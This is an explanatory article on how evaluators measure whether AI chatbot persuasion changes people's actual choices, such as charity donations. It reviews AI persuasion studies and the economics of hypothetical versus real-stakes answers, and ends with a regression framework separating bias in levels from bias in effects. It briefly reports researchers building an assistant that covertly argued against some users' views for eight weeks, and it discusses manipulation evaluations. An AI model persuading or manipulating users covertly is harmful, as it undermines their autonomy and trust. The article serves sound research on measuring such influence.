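# Measuring how AI model outputs change people's real decisions

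## What it means to measure influence on a real decision

Evaluations of AI influence test whether contact with an AI model changes what people think or do. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the contact is usually a typed conversation. Universities, government institutes and AI companies all run such studies, partly because anyone who can instruct a chatbot can tell it to argue for a candidate or a product. The concern is usually about behaviour, such as how people vote or what they do with their money, but most studies record opinions, which are much cheaper to collect.

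Suppose a chatbot talks with someone about a children's charity, and an evaluator wants to know whether the conversation influenced them. The evaluator could record at least six things. The person can rate the conversation, give an opinion of the charity before and after it, or say whether they would donate. The evaluator can offer them the chance to make a donation that looks real but is never processed, or one that does cost them money. Or the evaluator can wait some months and find out what the person gave in ordinary life, outside any study.

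Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the last of their four experiments, paid online participants chatted for about ten minutes about Save the Children, either with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, or with a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. They weren't told which. A third group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away.

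### Six things to record

A study that ends with someone's judgement of the model's output is a rating-based evaluation, whether the judge is the participant, a hired rater or another AI model. Participants in the Save the Children experiment rated their partner on 14 ways of persuading a donor, such as stirring emotion, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the scores are self-reports, and that people who felt generally convinced may have given higher scores on every item.

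In the first experiment of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), persuasiveness ratings and donations both favored AI-written charity appeals on average, but the ratings only weakly predicted how each person gave. The 658 American participants read six appeals, three by human writers and three by the model GPT-4.5. The appeals were short social media posts, not conversations. Participants rated each one and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the six charities. The AI appeals averaged 5.09 on a seven-point persuasiveness scale, against 4.84 for the human appeals, and received an average of 14.2% of the bonus each, against 12.7%. The correlation between an appeal's rating and the donation to it was only 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two measures put everything in the same order. The design probably explains part of this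 weak relationship, since a participant who found all six appeals convincing still had only ten cents to divide.

An attitude outcome is a person's stated opinion or belief, usually marked on a numbered scale. It concerns the topic rather than the chatbot, so someone can find the chatbot tiresome and still think better of the charity. The other three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes by asking participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. This may be the right measure for studying public opinion itself, but opinion is only a proxy for giving. As Caffier and colleagues point out, changing a stated belief in an anonymous survey often costs nothing, whereas a donation costs money.

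A participant who is asked "Would you donate?" makes a hypothetical choice, knowing that the answer has no consequences. A promise made just before a real decision is slightly different, but the participant can still make it without giving anything. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online conversations in which one human worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Afterwards, each worker privately entered an amount to donate. Of the 236 people who had agreed in the chat to donate, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said and 7 gave more. That means 37% gave nothing, although the paper prints 43%, which would fit a base of about 205 people. On either figure, an evaluator who read only the transcripts would have counted many non-donors as successes.

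In a believed-real choice, participants think their decision has consequences, but the researchers have invented them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used such a choice. After a conversation about a public policy, participants could donate some or all of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a non-profit that campaigned for their side. The non-profit did not exist, as the researchers explained at the end, but a participant who believed in it would have expected a donation to cost them money.

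A real-stakes choice is one that somebody carries out, so that money, goods, time or a signature changes hands. Dividing the £1 bonus qualifies because the more a participant gave to Save the Children, the less they kept. A study that uses either this or a believed-real donation is a behaviour-based evaluation, meaning that its result is something participants did. Real stakes can still be small: Hackenburg and colleagues call their own outcome low-stakes, and people may well give away a bonus they have just received more readily than a monthly sum from their salary.

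Giving in ordinary life months later is the hardest of the six to measure. About four and a half months after the conversation, the same team gave their participants a new £1 bonus and asked again. They could no longer detect any effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This follow-up is better than stopping on the first day, but it still measured a decision about a survey bonus, so we don't know whether anyone set up a standing order to Save the Children.

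### How real the outcome is, and how natural the setting

A study can be realistic in two separate ways. Its outcome can be real, in the sense that something changes hands. Its setting can also be natural, which means that people meet the influence in the course of their lives, for their own reasons, and preferably without knowing that a researcher is watching.

Social scientists have long made this distinction. Gerber and Green (2012), in *Field Experiments*, a standard textbook, judge how closely an experiment resembles the real world by four criteria: the treatment, the participants, the context and the outcome measure. An experiment can be realistic on one and unrealistic on another. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field experiments*, propose six factors and also list the stakes separately from the environment.

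The setting can change the result even when the money is real. Gerber and Green cite a pair of experiments by Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe on whether people eat more when a group splits the bill. People ate significantly more in an actual cafeteria, but when participants played an abstract version of the game for money in a nearby laboratory, the effect was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Attention is a more obvious concern with chatbots, because study participants are paid to sit through the conversation and ordinary users are not. Participants may also change their answers because they guess what the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. Real stakes discourage this by making it cost participants money, but a few pence may not be enough to prevent it.

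An experiment can take place in a natural setting without measuring what people actually do. Field experiments frequently rely on surveys for their results, as Coppock and Green (2015) observe in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*. In one of their examples, randomly chosen voters received mail from an actual candidate during an actual election, but the outcomes were the voters' own answers when interviewers asked days later whether they had voted and whom they preferred.

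In the chatbot counterpart, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant that 3,160 people used for everyday purposes. When an opening came up, the assistant argued against some users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone). The researchers then measured opinions on a five-point scale.

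Gerber and Green cite an experiment by Karlan and List as natural on both counts. Karlan and List worked with a charity and varied its fundraising letters. The recipients did not know they were in an experiment, and the outcome was what they donated. The experiment did not involve AI, but it is the closest example to the ideal version of the charity case.

| | Opinions | Real-stakes choices |
|---|---|---|
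| Paid study | Hackenburg and colleagues: agreement with a policy before and after a chat | Hackenburg and colleagues: donations from a £1 bonus after a chat |
| Everyday setting | Velez and colleagues: views on basic income after eight weeks with an assistant | Karlan and List: donations in response to a charity's letters |

The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Velez and colleagues let participants choose what to talk about but paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so "everyday" is only partly accurate.

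### The arithmetic of an experiment

An evaluator cannot measure the bot's influence simply by comparing people who chatted with it about the charity with people who did not. The first group would probably give more, but people who seek out a conversation about a charity may well be more generous to begin with. Gerber and Green make the same point about exam preparation courses, where students who enrol may score higher because they are richer or more motivated, whether or not the course helps. Comparing only people of the same age and income does not solve the problem, because nobody can list every hidden difference, let alone measure it.

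Random assignment solves this problem by letting chance decide who gets what. If 200 people are split at random into two groups of 100, generous people are equally likely to land in either group. One group talks to the chatbot about the charity, and the other, the control group, gets a comparison such as a chat about gardening. If 40 people in the chatbot group donate and 25 in the control group do, the treatment effect is the difference, 15 percentage points. A single experiment can still be off because of an unlucky split, but the average over many repetitions would be right.

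That difference, from 25 donors to 40, is 15 percentage points, or an increase of 60 per cent. Headlines often use the larger number. The Save the Children experiment measured the share of the bonus given away, so one percentage point is one penny per person. The AI raised donations by 21.3 points over the control group, about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 16.6 to 26.0.

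An odds ratio compares the two groups by their odds of donating, which are the number who donate divided by the number who do not. The odds are 40/60 in the chatbot group and 25/75 in the control group. The first is twice the second, so the odds ratio is 2.0. A ratio of 1.0 would mean no difference between the groups. An odds ratio on its own does not show how common the behaviour is. Going from 1 donor in 100 to 2 in 100 also gives an odds ratio of about 2, but it adds only one donor per 100 people instead of fifteen.

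Researchers often report effects on opinions in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If opinions of the charity have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, a shift of 5 points is 0.25 standard deviations. Using this unit lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but few people have an intuitive sense of how large a standard deviation is.

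A result from Velez and colleagues shows how much the choice of unit affects how large an effect seems. In their final survey, some participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on the five-point scale, which sounds modest. The researchers also recoded one of the questions as a yes-or-no vote on a proposal, and the effect became 21 percentage points, which sounds enormous. The recoding counts a neutral answer as a no, so moving one step up from the middle of the scale switches a person's answer from no to yes. Nobody actually voted, so the 21 points still measure a change in attitudes rather than votes.

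The comparison group needs the same scrutiny as the unit. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasion with a chat about a neutral topic, so they measured the effect of persuasion relative to no persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that also argued for one side. An odds ratio of 1.0 in their study therefore means that the chatbot did no better than the cards, not that it had no influence.

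### Claims about manipulation and the evidence behind them

Companies and regulators already make claims that depend on these measurements. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to manipulation or related ideas in the documents that accompany their models, and the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro are based on their methods. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The rule concerns consequences, and a shift on an opinion scale does not show that anyone lost savings or took the wrong medicine.

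Yet most of the evidence comes from opinion scales. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which did record real petition signatures, describes earlier work as overwhelmingly about attitudes. Velez and colleagues also object that nearly all of the evidence comes from surveys that pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Some evaluations don't measure influence on ordinary people at all. This is true of three of the five methods listed in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI: tests of whether a model complies with a request to influence someone, conversations with simulated users, and attacks by expert testers. The other two are the analysis of chat logs after release and randomised experiments with people.

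The gap also appears in official assessments. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found measurable changes in belief in experiments but little evidence of AI-generated content manipulating people at scale, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. This could mean that large-scale manipulation is rare, or that few people have looked for it with a measure that would detect it.

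Opinions and ratings can still serve as a surrogate outcome, a measure that is easier to collect and stands in for the outcome of interest, if effects on the surrogate predict effects on that outcome. For a charity chatbot, this means that the conversations that raise opinions of the charity the most must also be the ones that raise donations the most, which researchers can check only by recording both. It is not enough that people who like the charity more also give more, because that would be true without the chatbot.

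## When hypothetical answers differ from real choices

For decades, economists have compared what people say they would pay with what they do pay, usually to value things that have no price. For example, a government that wants to know what a clean coastline is worth to the public has to ask, because nobody can buy one. To find out how far to trust the answers, researchers ask the same kind of question about something they can sell, and then offer it for sale. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) describes a test by Cummings, Harrison and Rutström with a juicer, chocolate and a calculator, in which 31% of people said they would buy when the question was hypothetical, but 9% bought when they had to pay.

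The bias in levels is the difference between the average hypothetical answer and the average real-stakes choice. Economists usually call it hypothetical bias, and Fitzgerald (2026) calls it "classical hypothetical bias". Economists often express it as a ratio. If people say on average that they would pay $20 for a lamp and then pay $10, the ratio is 2 and they have overstated by 100%. For surveys of this kind, Fitzgerald's *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* gives estimates of overstatement from 35% to 200%, or ratios from 1.35 to 3.

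### How large the gap is

Several meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, have estimated the gap between hypothetical and real willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for something. List and Gallet published an early one in 2001. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) used stricter rules for including studies. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) has the largest collection of studies in the table below. The headline figure for that paper comes from a university press article, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018). Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019) are health economists, but only 36 of the 159 comparisons in their paper, *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, concern health. *Accurately measuring willingness to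 pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) covers only things that people buy in shops.

| Meta-analysis | Material | Method | Hypothetical answer divided by real payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet (2001) | 29 studies, 58 ratios | Regression on features of each study's design | Mean about 3 |
| Murphy and colleagues (2005) | 28 studies, 83 ratios | Regression, using only studies with the same question format for both answers | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
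| Penn and Hu (2018) | 131 studies | Meta-analysis of published and unpublished work | About 2 |
| Kanya and colleagues (2019) | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | Simple average of 84 comparisons; weighted pooling of 54 | 3.2 simple, 1.79 pooled |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) | 77 studies, 115 effects | Model that allows for several results from one study | About 1.21 |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of average. Fitzgerald's lower figure of 35% is the median overstatement in the data of Murphy and colleagues, while his upper figure of 200% is a mean. The mean ratio in the Murphy data is 2.60, an overstatement of 160%, so comparing only means narrows the range to 160% to 200%. The mean in that data is well above the median because a few ratios are very large. Half of the ratios lie between 0.85 and 1.50, but the largest is 25, and the ten highest average 10.3, compared with 1.54 for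 the other 73.

The results of a meta-analysis also depend on which studies it includes. In a 2003 working paper, Murphy and colleagues rechecked List and Gallet's data and found 16 apparent coding errors, which changed the numbers but not the conclusions. Two extreme ratios, 28.20 and 25.79, had a larger effect. Both came from one study by Brookshire and Coursey, who let people name any sum in the hypothetical version but held an auction in the real one, so the ratios mix the effect of real money with the effect of a different question. For their own meta-analysis, Murphy and colleagues excluded such mismatched comparisons and studies that did not report payments in money, which left 28 of the 59 studies they had found.

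Dropping extreme results isn't obviously right either. Murphy and colleagues found no pattern in their largest ratios and thought it premature to dismiss them as outliers. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, notes that some researchers have removed such data arbitrarily. An evaluator planning a new survey can reasonably expect a modest overstatement, but has a small chance of getting a very large one and no good way to predict it.

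The two figures from Kanya and colleagues differ because they weight the comparisons differently. The average of 3.2 counts every comparison equally. The pooled estimate of 1.79, with an interval from 1.56 to 2.04, gives more weight to the more precise comparisons and leaves out those without enough information to judge precision. Even then, about 97% of the variation between comparisons was beyond what chance would explain. The narrow interval is for the average across these very different comparisons, so it doesn't show the likely bias in the next study.

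The gap also varies by type of good. In the same review, the simple average ratio of hypothetical to real values was 5.99 for the environment, 2.27 for other goods and 1.75 for health. The health figure is weak evidence that people are more truthful about health, because it rests on only nine comparisons and about 90% of the health comparisons in the whole review used different question formats for the hypothetical and real answers. The smallest gap, 21%, is for the consumer goods in Schmidt and Bijmolt's analysis.

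### How often it appears

Harrison and Rutström reviewed the same kind of study without trying to explain the differences. Murphy and colleagues report that 34 of their 39 comparisons showed an overstatement, with a mean of about 300% and a median closer to 67%. Fitzgerald counts 16 of the 35 studies in the review as reporting a statistically significant bias and only two as reporting no bias. Many of the individual studies are therefore inconclusive, and the evidence comes mostly from how consistently their results point in the same direction.

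Apparent exceptions, where hypothetical and real choices match, can be hard to confirm. Dickie, Fisher and Gerking asked some people how many pints of strawberries they would buy and sold strawberries to others, and concluded that the hypothetical and real purchases agreed. According to Murphy and colleagues, Harrison and Rutström reanalyzed the data and found mixed results, with hypothetical values averaging 58% higher than real ones.

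Camerer and Hogarth's review was broader, covering 74 studies that varied how much money participants could earn from their decisions, in tasks ranging from memory tests to bargaining. Fitzgerald counts 36 studies in the review that compare hypothetical with real stakes, and in 26 of these (72%) the stakes changed the typical value of at least one outcome. Yet Camerer and Hogarth say that the most common result is no effect on average performance. Both can be true because many of the 74 studies compared low pay with higher pay, and raising pay made a difference less often than introducing it. Fitzgerald also counts a study if any one of its outcomes changed, which makes an effect more likely to be recorded. Camerer and Hogarth included the studies they happened to know, plus those from four leading economics journals, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay.

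### Choices that come out the same

For some kinds of decision, real money seems to make little difference to the average answer. The best-supported case is patience, which economists measure by offering a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. In *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020) gave 20 such choices to 119 students in Seville and 721 adults in rural Nigeria. They randomly assigned participants to paid or hypothetical choices, and the two groups' answers were mostly the same. Most earlier studies had also found no difference, but with samples of 6 to 60 people they could easily have missed one. Fitzgerald cites a later meta-analysis that also found no significant difference in discount rates, the rates at which people mark down future money.

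Real payment is an imperfect benchmark for patience. Someone who doubts that the researchers will come back in a month with a larger sum will take a smaller one today, however patient they are. Brañas-Garza and colleagues point out that this problem is worse in poor communities, where people often lack bank accounts or change phone numbers, and that expected inflation has a similar effect. A hypothetical question can stipulate that the money will arrive.

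The findings on gambles are less uniform. In a 2021 experiment cited by Fitzgerald, people chose the safer gamble about equally often with and without real money. The experiment used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter and so gives better evidence than a failure to find one. A second recent experiment also found no significant difference. But of the older studies that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, three found no effect on attitudes to risk, and all but one of those that did find an effect found that real stakes made people more cautious.

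People also tend to score about the same on reasoning tests whether the stakes are real or hypothetical. Fitzgerald cites a meta-analysis of the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, and an experiment with three kinds of reasoning problem. Neither found a significant difference. The likely reason is that more effort often wouldn't help. Camerer and Hogarth describe a study in which participants heard four digits and repeated them with 0 or 1 added to each. Their pupils widened more when the pay was higher, a sign that they were trying harder, but they got no more answers right, because they already got 88% right with low pay.

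Financial incentives do improve performance when trying harder helps. In a memory task from the same review, participants who earned ten cents an item recalled 12.0 items on average, against 9.8 for those on a flat fee. Incentives can also make performance worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Participants without a financial incentive mostly used the formula and got 66% right. Those paid for correct answers tended to use their own judgement instead and got 63% right.

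These results all concern averages, and Fitzgerald argues that they do not show whether an intervention would have the same effect on paid and unpaid participants.

### One pound or five

The dictator game is the closest of these experiments to the charity decisions that AI evaluators use. One participant receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, 1,195 British participants divided £1 online, either for real, hypothetically, or with a one-in-ten chance of payment. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups. Across the whole sample, people gave about 42%, which is high for this game, and more than 60% split the money equally.

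The researchers repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants. This time people kept more when the money was real, while hypothetical giving stayed about the same as before. The researchers conclude that £1 may be too little for people to treat as money, so the "real" group in the first experiment behaved almost as if the choice were hypothetical. The second experiment had only about a hundred people in each group, and the two sums were tested in separate experiments, so the difference between the £1 and £5 results needs to be replicated. It still matters for the £1 bonus that Hackenburg and colleagues used to measure donations to Save the Children, because choices about such a small sum may resemble survey answers even when the money is real.

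A third experiment found that people often don't realize a hypothetical game is unpaid. In it, 299 people each read one of three descriptions of an unpaid dictator game and said whether they expected real money to be involved. When the instructions used the word "hypothetical", only about 30% understood that nobody would be paid. When the instructions asked people to imagine the situation, about 10% did. Only a plain statement that they would earn no real money cleared up the confusion. How much people gave was more closely related to what they believed about payment than to the instructions they read. Some of the studies that found no gap may therefore have compared people who were playing for money with people who wrongly believed they were.

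### What separates the cases

Kanya and colleagues cite an extreme example, a study by Brown and Taylor on protecting rainforest. On average, women said they would give $27.97 but gave $3.23, and men said they would give $72.22 but gave $6.14. The ratios of stated to actual donations, roughly 9 for women and 12 for men, are much higher than the ratio for strawberries.

Rainforest protection is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they have paid. List and Gallet found a larger bias for public goods than for private ones, and that result held in every check in the 2003 working paper. It was less stable in Murphy and colleagues' data, where it appeared when their statistical model allowed for group settings such as classrooms, but not when the model allowed for student participants instead. In Kanya and colleagues' review, the simple average ratios were 4.92 for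 purely public goods and 2.49 for purely private ones. The direction of the difference is fairly well established, but its cause isn't. Studies of public goods usually ask for donations, which had a higher ratio (4.53) than fees (2.83) in the same review, so the type of payment may explain some of the difference.

Hypothetical bias may depend on social approval rather than on whether the good is public. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes a pair of experiments by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which people overstated what they would contribute to a wildlife campaign but showed no significant bias in choices about a voucher for their own use. A study by Taylor and colleagues similarly found no significant bias for a private good and a significantly larger bias for planting trees in public places. Camerer and Hogarth's review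 also fits this pattern, since it found that people are more generous in hypothetical dictator games than in real ones and overstate their intention to vote. Evidence from several methods mostly agrees, but few experiments have varied the moral character of a choice while holding everything else fixed.

The third pattern is that the bias tends to be larger when more money is involved. Murphy and colleagues found that the stated sum was the best predictor of the bias. Their simplest equation predicts a ratio of 1.84 when people say $7.18 and 2.59 when they say $26.55. Murphy and colleagues also write that the ratio at $10 is essentially 1, but their published equation gives about 2. Part of this pattern is built into the calculation, because the stated sum is the numerator of the ratio, so any group that exaggerates will have both a high stated sum and a high ratio. Schmidt and Bijmolt also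 found more bias for products of higher value, and results from the dictator games suggest the same. These studies don't establish how much money is enough to make a choice feel real.

Other proposed patterns are too inconsistent to use. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias when researchers inferred a price from people's choices than when they asked for it directly. The two analyses also disagree about whether the gap is larger or smaller when the same people answer both the hypothetical and the real version. Murphy and colleagues found more bias in studies of students, but could not separate this from the effect of answering in a group. Crane reports that Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than anyone else.

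It is also unclear whether people exaggerate the payment they would demand for giving something up, which economists call willingness to accept. List and Gallet found a larger bias there than for willingness to pay, but the difference disappeared when Murphy and colleagues removed the two extreme ratios from Brookshire and Coursey. Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, later collected 86 records from 21 studies. Most showed no bias, or less bias than is usual for willingness to pay. In their own field experiment with a container of honey, Penn and Hu found no significant difference between real and hypothetical answers.

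### Why the answers diverge

Economists have no agreed theory of the gap, as Murphy and colleagues complain, but they have several partial explanations. The simplest is that generosity costs nothing in a hypothetical choice. People like to appear generous or helpful, but when real money is at stake they also want to keep it. Camerer and Hogarth interpret the results on dictator games, gambles and purchases in this way. The workers in Wang and colleagues' study who promised a donation in the chat and then gave nothing could also have wanted to appear generous, since agreeing was the easiest way to please the person asking.

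Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter argue that people also exaggerate because they enjoy thinking well of themselves, which would explain why the bias appeared for wildlife and not for the voucher. If they are right, real payment reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Someone who gives real money in an experiment may still do so partly to feel good about themselves, and may give more than they would at home with no study to remind them of the cause.

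Another explanation is that people think less when nothing depends on the answer. When correct answers earned money, participants in one study in Camerer and Hogarth's review spent 5.7 minutes on a set of problems instead of 4.2, and they made slightly fewer errors. Real stakes also tend to make answers less scattered. But carelessness should push answers in both directions, so it cannot easily explain why hypothetical answers are nearly always higher than real ones. It might explain the gap for rare purchases. If only 9% of people would really buy a juicer, many more people could say yes by mistake than could say no by mistake. The explanation does not fit the dictator game, where hypothetical answers were less scattered than real ones, with more people settling on an equal split.

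Finally, people may believe that a survey will influence policy. For example, a council might ask residents what they would pay for a new park. A resident who wants the park has good reason to exaggerate if they think high answers will get it built but don't expect to be charged. Residents who expect to pay the amount they state have less reason to exaggerate. Haghani and colleagues describe work by Vossler and colleagues, who concluded that hypothetical surveys about public goods can get truthful answers if people think their choices have more than a weak chance of affecting policy. Believing that a survey will influence policy can therefore make answers more or less truthful, depending on whether people also expect to pay.

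### Methods for reducing the bias

Researchers have tried to correct hypothetical answers without making anyone pay. The most common method is a warning script, known as "cheap talk", which tells participants that people often overstate what they would pay and asks them not to. According to Crane, it reduced the gap between stated and real values by 41% in the 2018 meta-analysis. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 67 cheap talk studies and found that the script lowered stated values by about 20%. The two figures roughly agree. If people say they would pay $20 but would really pay $10, a 20% cut lowers the answer to $16, closing 40% of the gap.

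The script works better when the real bias is larger, and it worked better for public goods or when researchers combined it with a reminder about people's budgets. But participants learn from the script which way their answers ought to move, so some of the drop could be a demand effect, where people give a lower number because the researcher has more or less asked for one.

Researchers can follow a hypothetical question with a certainty question, in which participants say how sure they are that they would really pay. They then adjust the results, for instance by counting an unsure "yes" as a "no". Crane reports that this reduces the bias by 99%. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that the method can remove the bias entirely, but also that it can overcorrect, and they call for more tests against binding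 payments. The difficulty is choosing how sure a participant must be for a "yes" to count. Researchers who also have data on real payments can pick the cut-off that reproduces them, but then they hardly need the hypothetical answers. Without that data, they have to guess, using a cut-off from another study.

A survey is consequential when participants believe their answers matter, usually because the results may influence an actual decision. Crane reports that this reduces the gap between hypothetical and real choices by 95%. The method follows most directly from the explanation about policy, but it works only if participants believe the claim, and it requires a real decision for their answers to influence. A council planning a park can honestly say that it will read the results, but a researcher who invents a decision is deceiving participants into thinking a hypothetical choice is real.

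Some researchers ask participants to swear an oath to answer honestly. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues list the oath among a dozen or so methods and judge the evidence for these methods to be favourable overall, with some variation. Crane gives no percentage for the oath, so there is no figure to compare with the other three. An oath might do little for participants who sincerely but wrongly believe that they would pay.

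The reductions of 95% and 99% deserve some caution because they come from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Comparisons within the same study are more reliable. Murphy and colleagues found nine studies that reported results both with and without some correction, and the average ratio was lower with the correction in all nine. The mean fell from 5.42 to 1.59 and the median from 2.66 to 1.18. But these studies had an unusually large bias before correction, so a correction would reduce the bias less in a typical survey.

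Many tests of these methods include no real payments for comparison. Haghani and colleagues distinguish tests that measure a corrected answer against a realistic benchmark from tests that only compare two hypothetical groups, one with the correction and one without. The second kind can show that a warning lowered people's answers, but not that it brought them closer to what they would really choose. Lower answers are more accurate only if the original answers were too high, and the experiments on honey and patience suggest that this is not always so.

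## Why a gap in answers is not a gap in effects

Researchers use warning scripts, certainty questions and oaths to bring the average hypothetical answer closer to the average real choice. That is the right goal when a government wants to know what a coastline is worth, but someone evaluating a charity chatbot wants to know how much it changes donations. If people exaggerate their generosity by the same amount with or without the chatbot, the exaggeration cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one group's average from the other's.

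Fitzgerald distinguishes elicitation experiments from intervention experiments. An elicitation experiment measures an average, such as what people would pay for a lamp, without trying to change it. An intervention experiment gives some participants something that might change their choice and measures the treatment effect. Many early experiments in economics were elicitation experiments, and economists designed their tests for hypothetical bias with averages in mind. Most modern experiments, including any chatbot study with a control group, are intervention experiments. The error that matters in an intervention experiment is the bias in effects, which is the difference between the treatment effect on hypothetical choices and the treatment effect on real ones.

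Most tests of hypothetical bias cannot measure a gap in effects, because they compare a paid group with an unpaid one and give neither group a chatbot or any other intervention. Researchers still cite these tests to justify using data from experiments without real money. According to Fitzgerald, 46 articles had cited one or both of two studies that found no gap in answers, one on risk and one on patience, by June 2025, and 15 of them did so for this purpose.

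### The two biases in symbols

Measuring the bias in effects takes four groups. The evaluator randomly decides whether each person talks to the charity chatbot or to one about gardening, and separately whether their donation decision is real or hypothetical. Economists call this a 2×2 factorial experiment. Fitzgerald describes its results with a regression equation, which builds each person's answer out of separate parts:

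Y = α + β₁·D + β₂·S + β₃·(D × S) + error

- Y is the outcome, for example 1 if the person donates and 0 if they don't.
- D is 1 for people who talk to the charity chatbot and 0 for everyone else.
- S is 1 if the choice is hypothetical and 0 if it is real.
- D × S is 1 only for people who talk to the charity chatbot and also make a hypothetical choice.
- α is the average real choice without the charity chatbot.
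- β₁ is the chatbot's effect on real choices.
- β₂ is the gap between hypothetical and real choices among people who did not talk to the charity chatbot.
- β₃ is whatever the chatbot adds to hypothetical choices beyond what it adds to real ones.
- The error covers everything else that makes people differ. Random assignment stops it from favouring any group on average.

Putting 0 or 1 in place of D and S gives the average for each group.

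| | Real choice (S = 0) | Hypothetical choice (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No charity chatbot (D = 0) | α | α + β₂ |
| Charity chatbot (D = 1) | α + β₁ | α + β₁ + β₂ + β₃ |

The chatbot's effect is the bottom row minus the top row. For real choices this is β₁. For hypothetical choices it is β₁ + β₃, because α and β₂ appear in both rows and cancel out. The bias in effects is the difference between these two effects:

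Bias in effects = (β₁ + β₃) − β₁ = β₃

The bias in levels compares the columns instead. Hypothetical answers differ from real ones by β₂ without the charity chatbot and by β₂ + β₃ with it. The overall gap is an average of the two, weighted by how many people are in each row. E[D] stands for the average of D, which is the share of participants who talk to the charity chatbot:

Bias in levels = (1 − E[D])·β₂ + E[D]·(β₂ + β₃) = β₂ + E[D]·β₃

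If half of the participants talk to the charity chatbot, the bias in levels is β₂ plus half of β₃. A researcher who knows only that total cannot work out β₃, which could be large, zero or of the opposite sign.

### Two invented chatbots

Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people who make a real donation from 30% to 40%, and the share who say they would donate from 25% to 45%. If the groups are the same size, the average is 35% for both real and hypothetical choices, so an ordinary test for hypothetical bias would find no gap. But the chatbot's effect is 10 percentage points on real donations and 20 on hypothetical ones. In the equation, β₂ is −5 and β₃ is +10, so the average gap, β₂ + β₃/2, is zero.

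The averages match only because the groups are the same size. If 80% of participants had talked to the charity chatbot, the average would be 38% for real choices and 41% for hypothetical ones, but the bias in effects would still be 10 points.

Now suppose another chatbot raises real donations from 10% to 20% and hypothetical ones from 50% to 60%. The averages are 15% and 55%, so a forecast of the charity's income based on the hypothetical answers would be far too high. But the chatbot's effect is 10 points in both cases, so β₂ is 40 and β₃ is zero.

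| | Real donations | Hypothetical donations | Bias in levels | Bias in effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot | 30% to 40% | 25% to 45% | 0 points | +10 points |
| Second chatbot | 10% to 20% | 50% to 60% | +40 points | 0 points |

The second chatbot's bias in effects is zero only when effects are measured in percentage points. The number of real donors doubled, while the number of hypothetical donors rose by only a fifth. The odds ratio is 2.25 for real donations and 1.5 for hypothetical ones, so a study that reported odds ratios would show a bias in effects.

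A large enough bias in levels can also produce a bias in effects, because a percentage cannot go above 100. If 95% of people already say they would donate, no chatbot can add 10 points. Fitzgerald is still right that one bias cannot be calculated from the other.

### Three experiments reanalysed

To see whether the two biases differ in real data, Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and something else.

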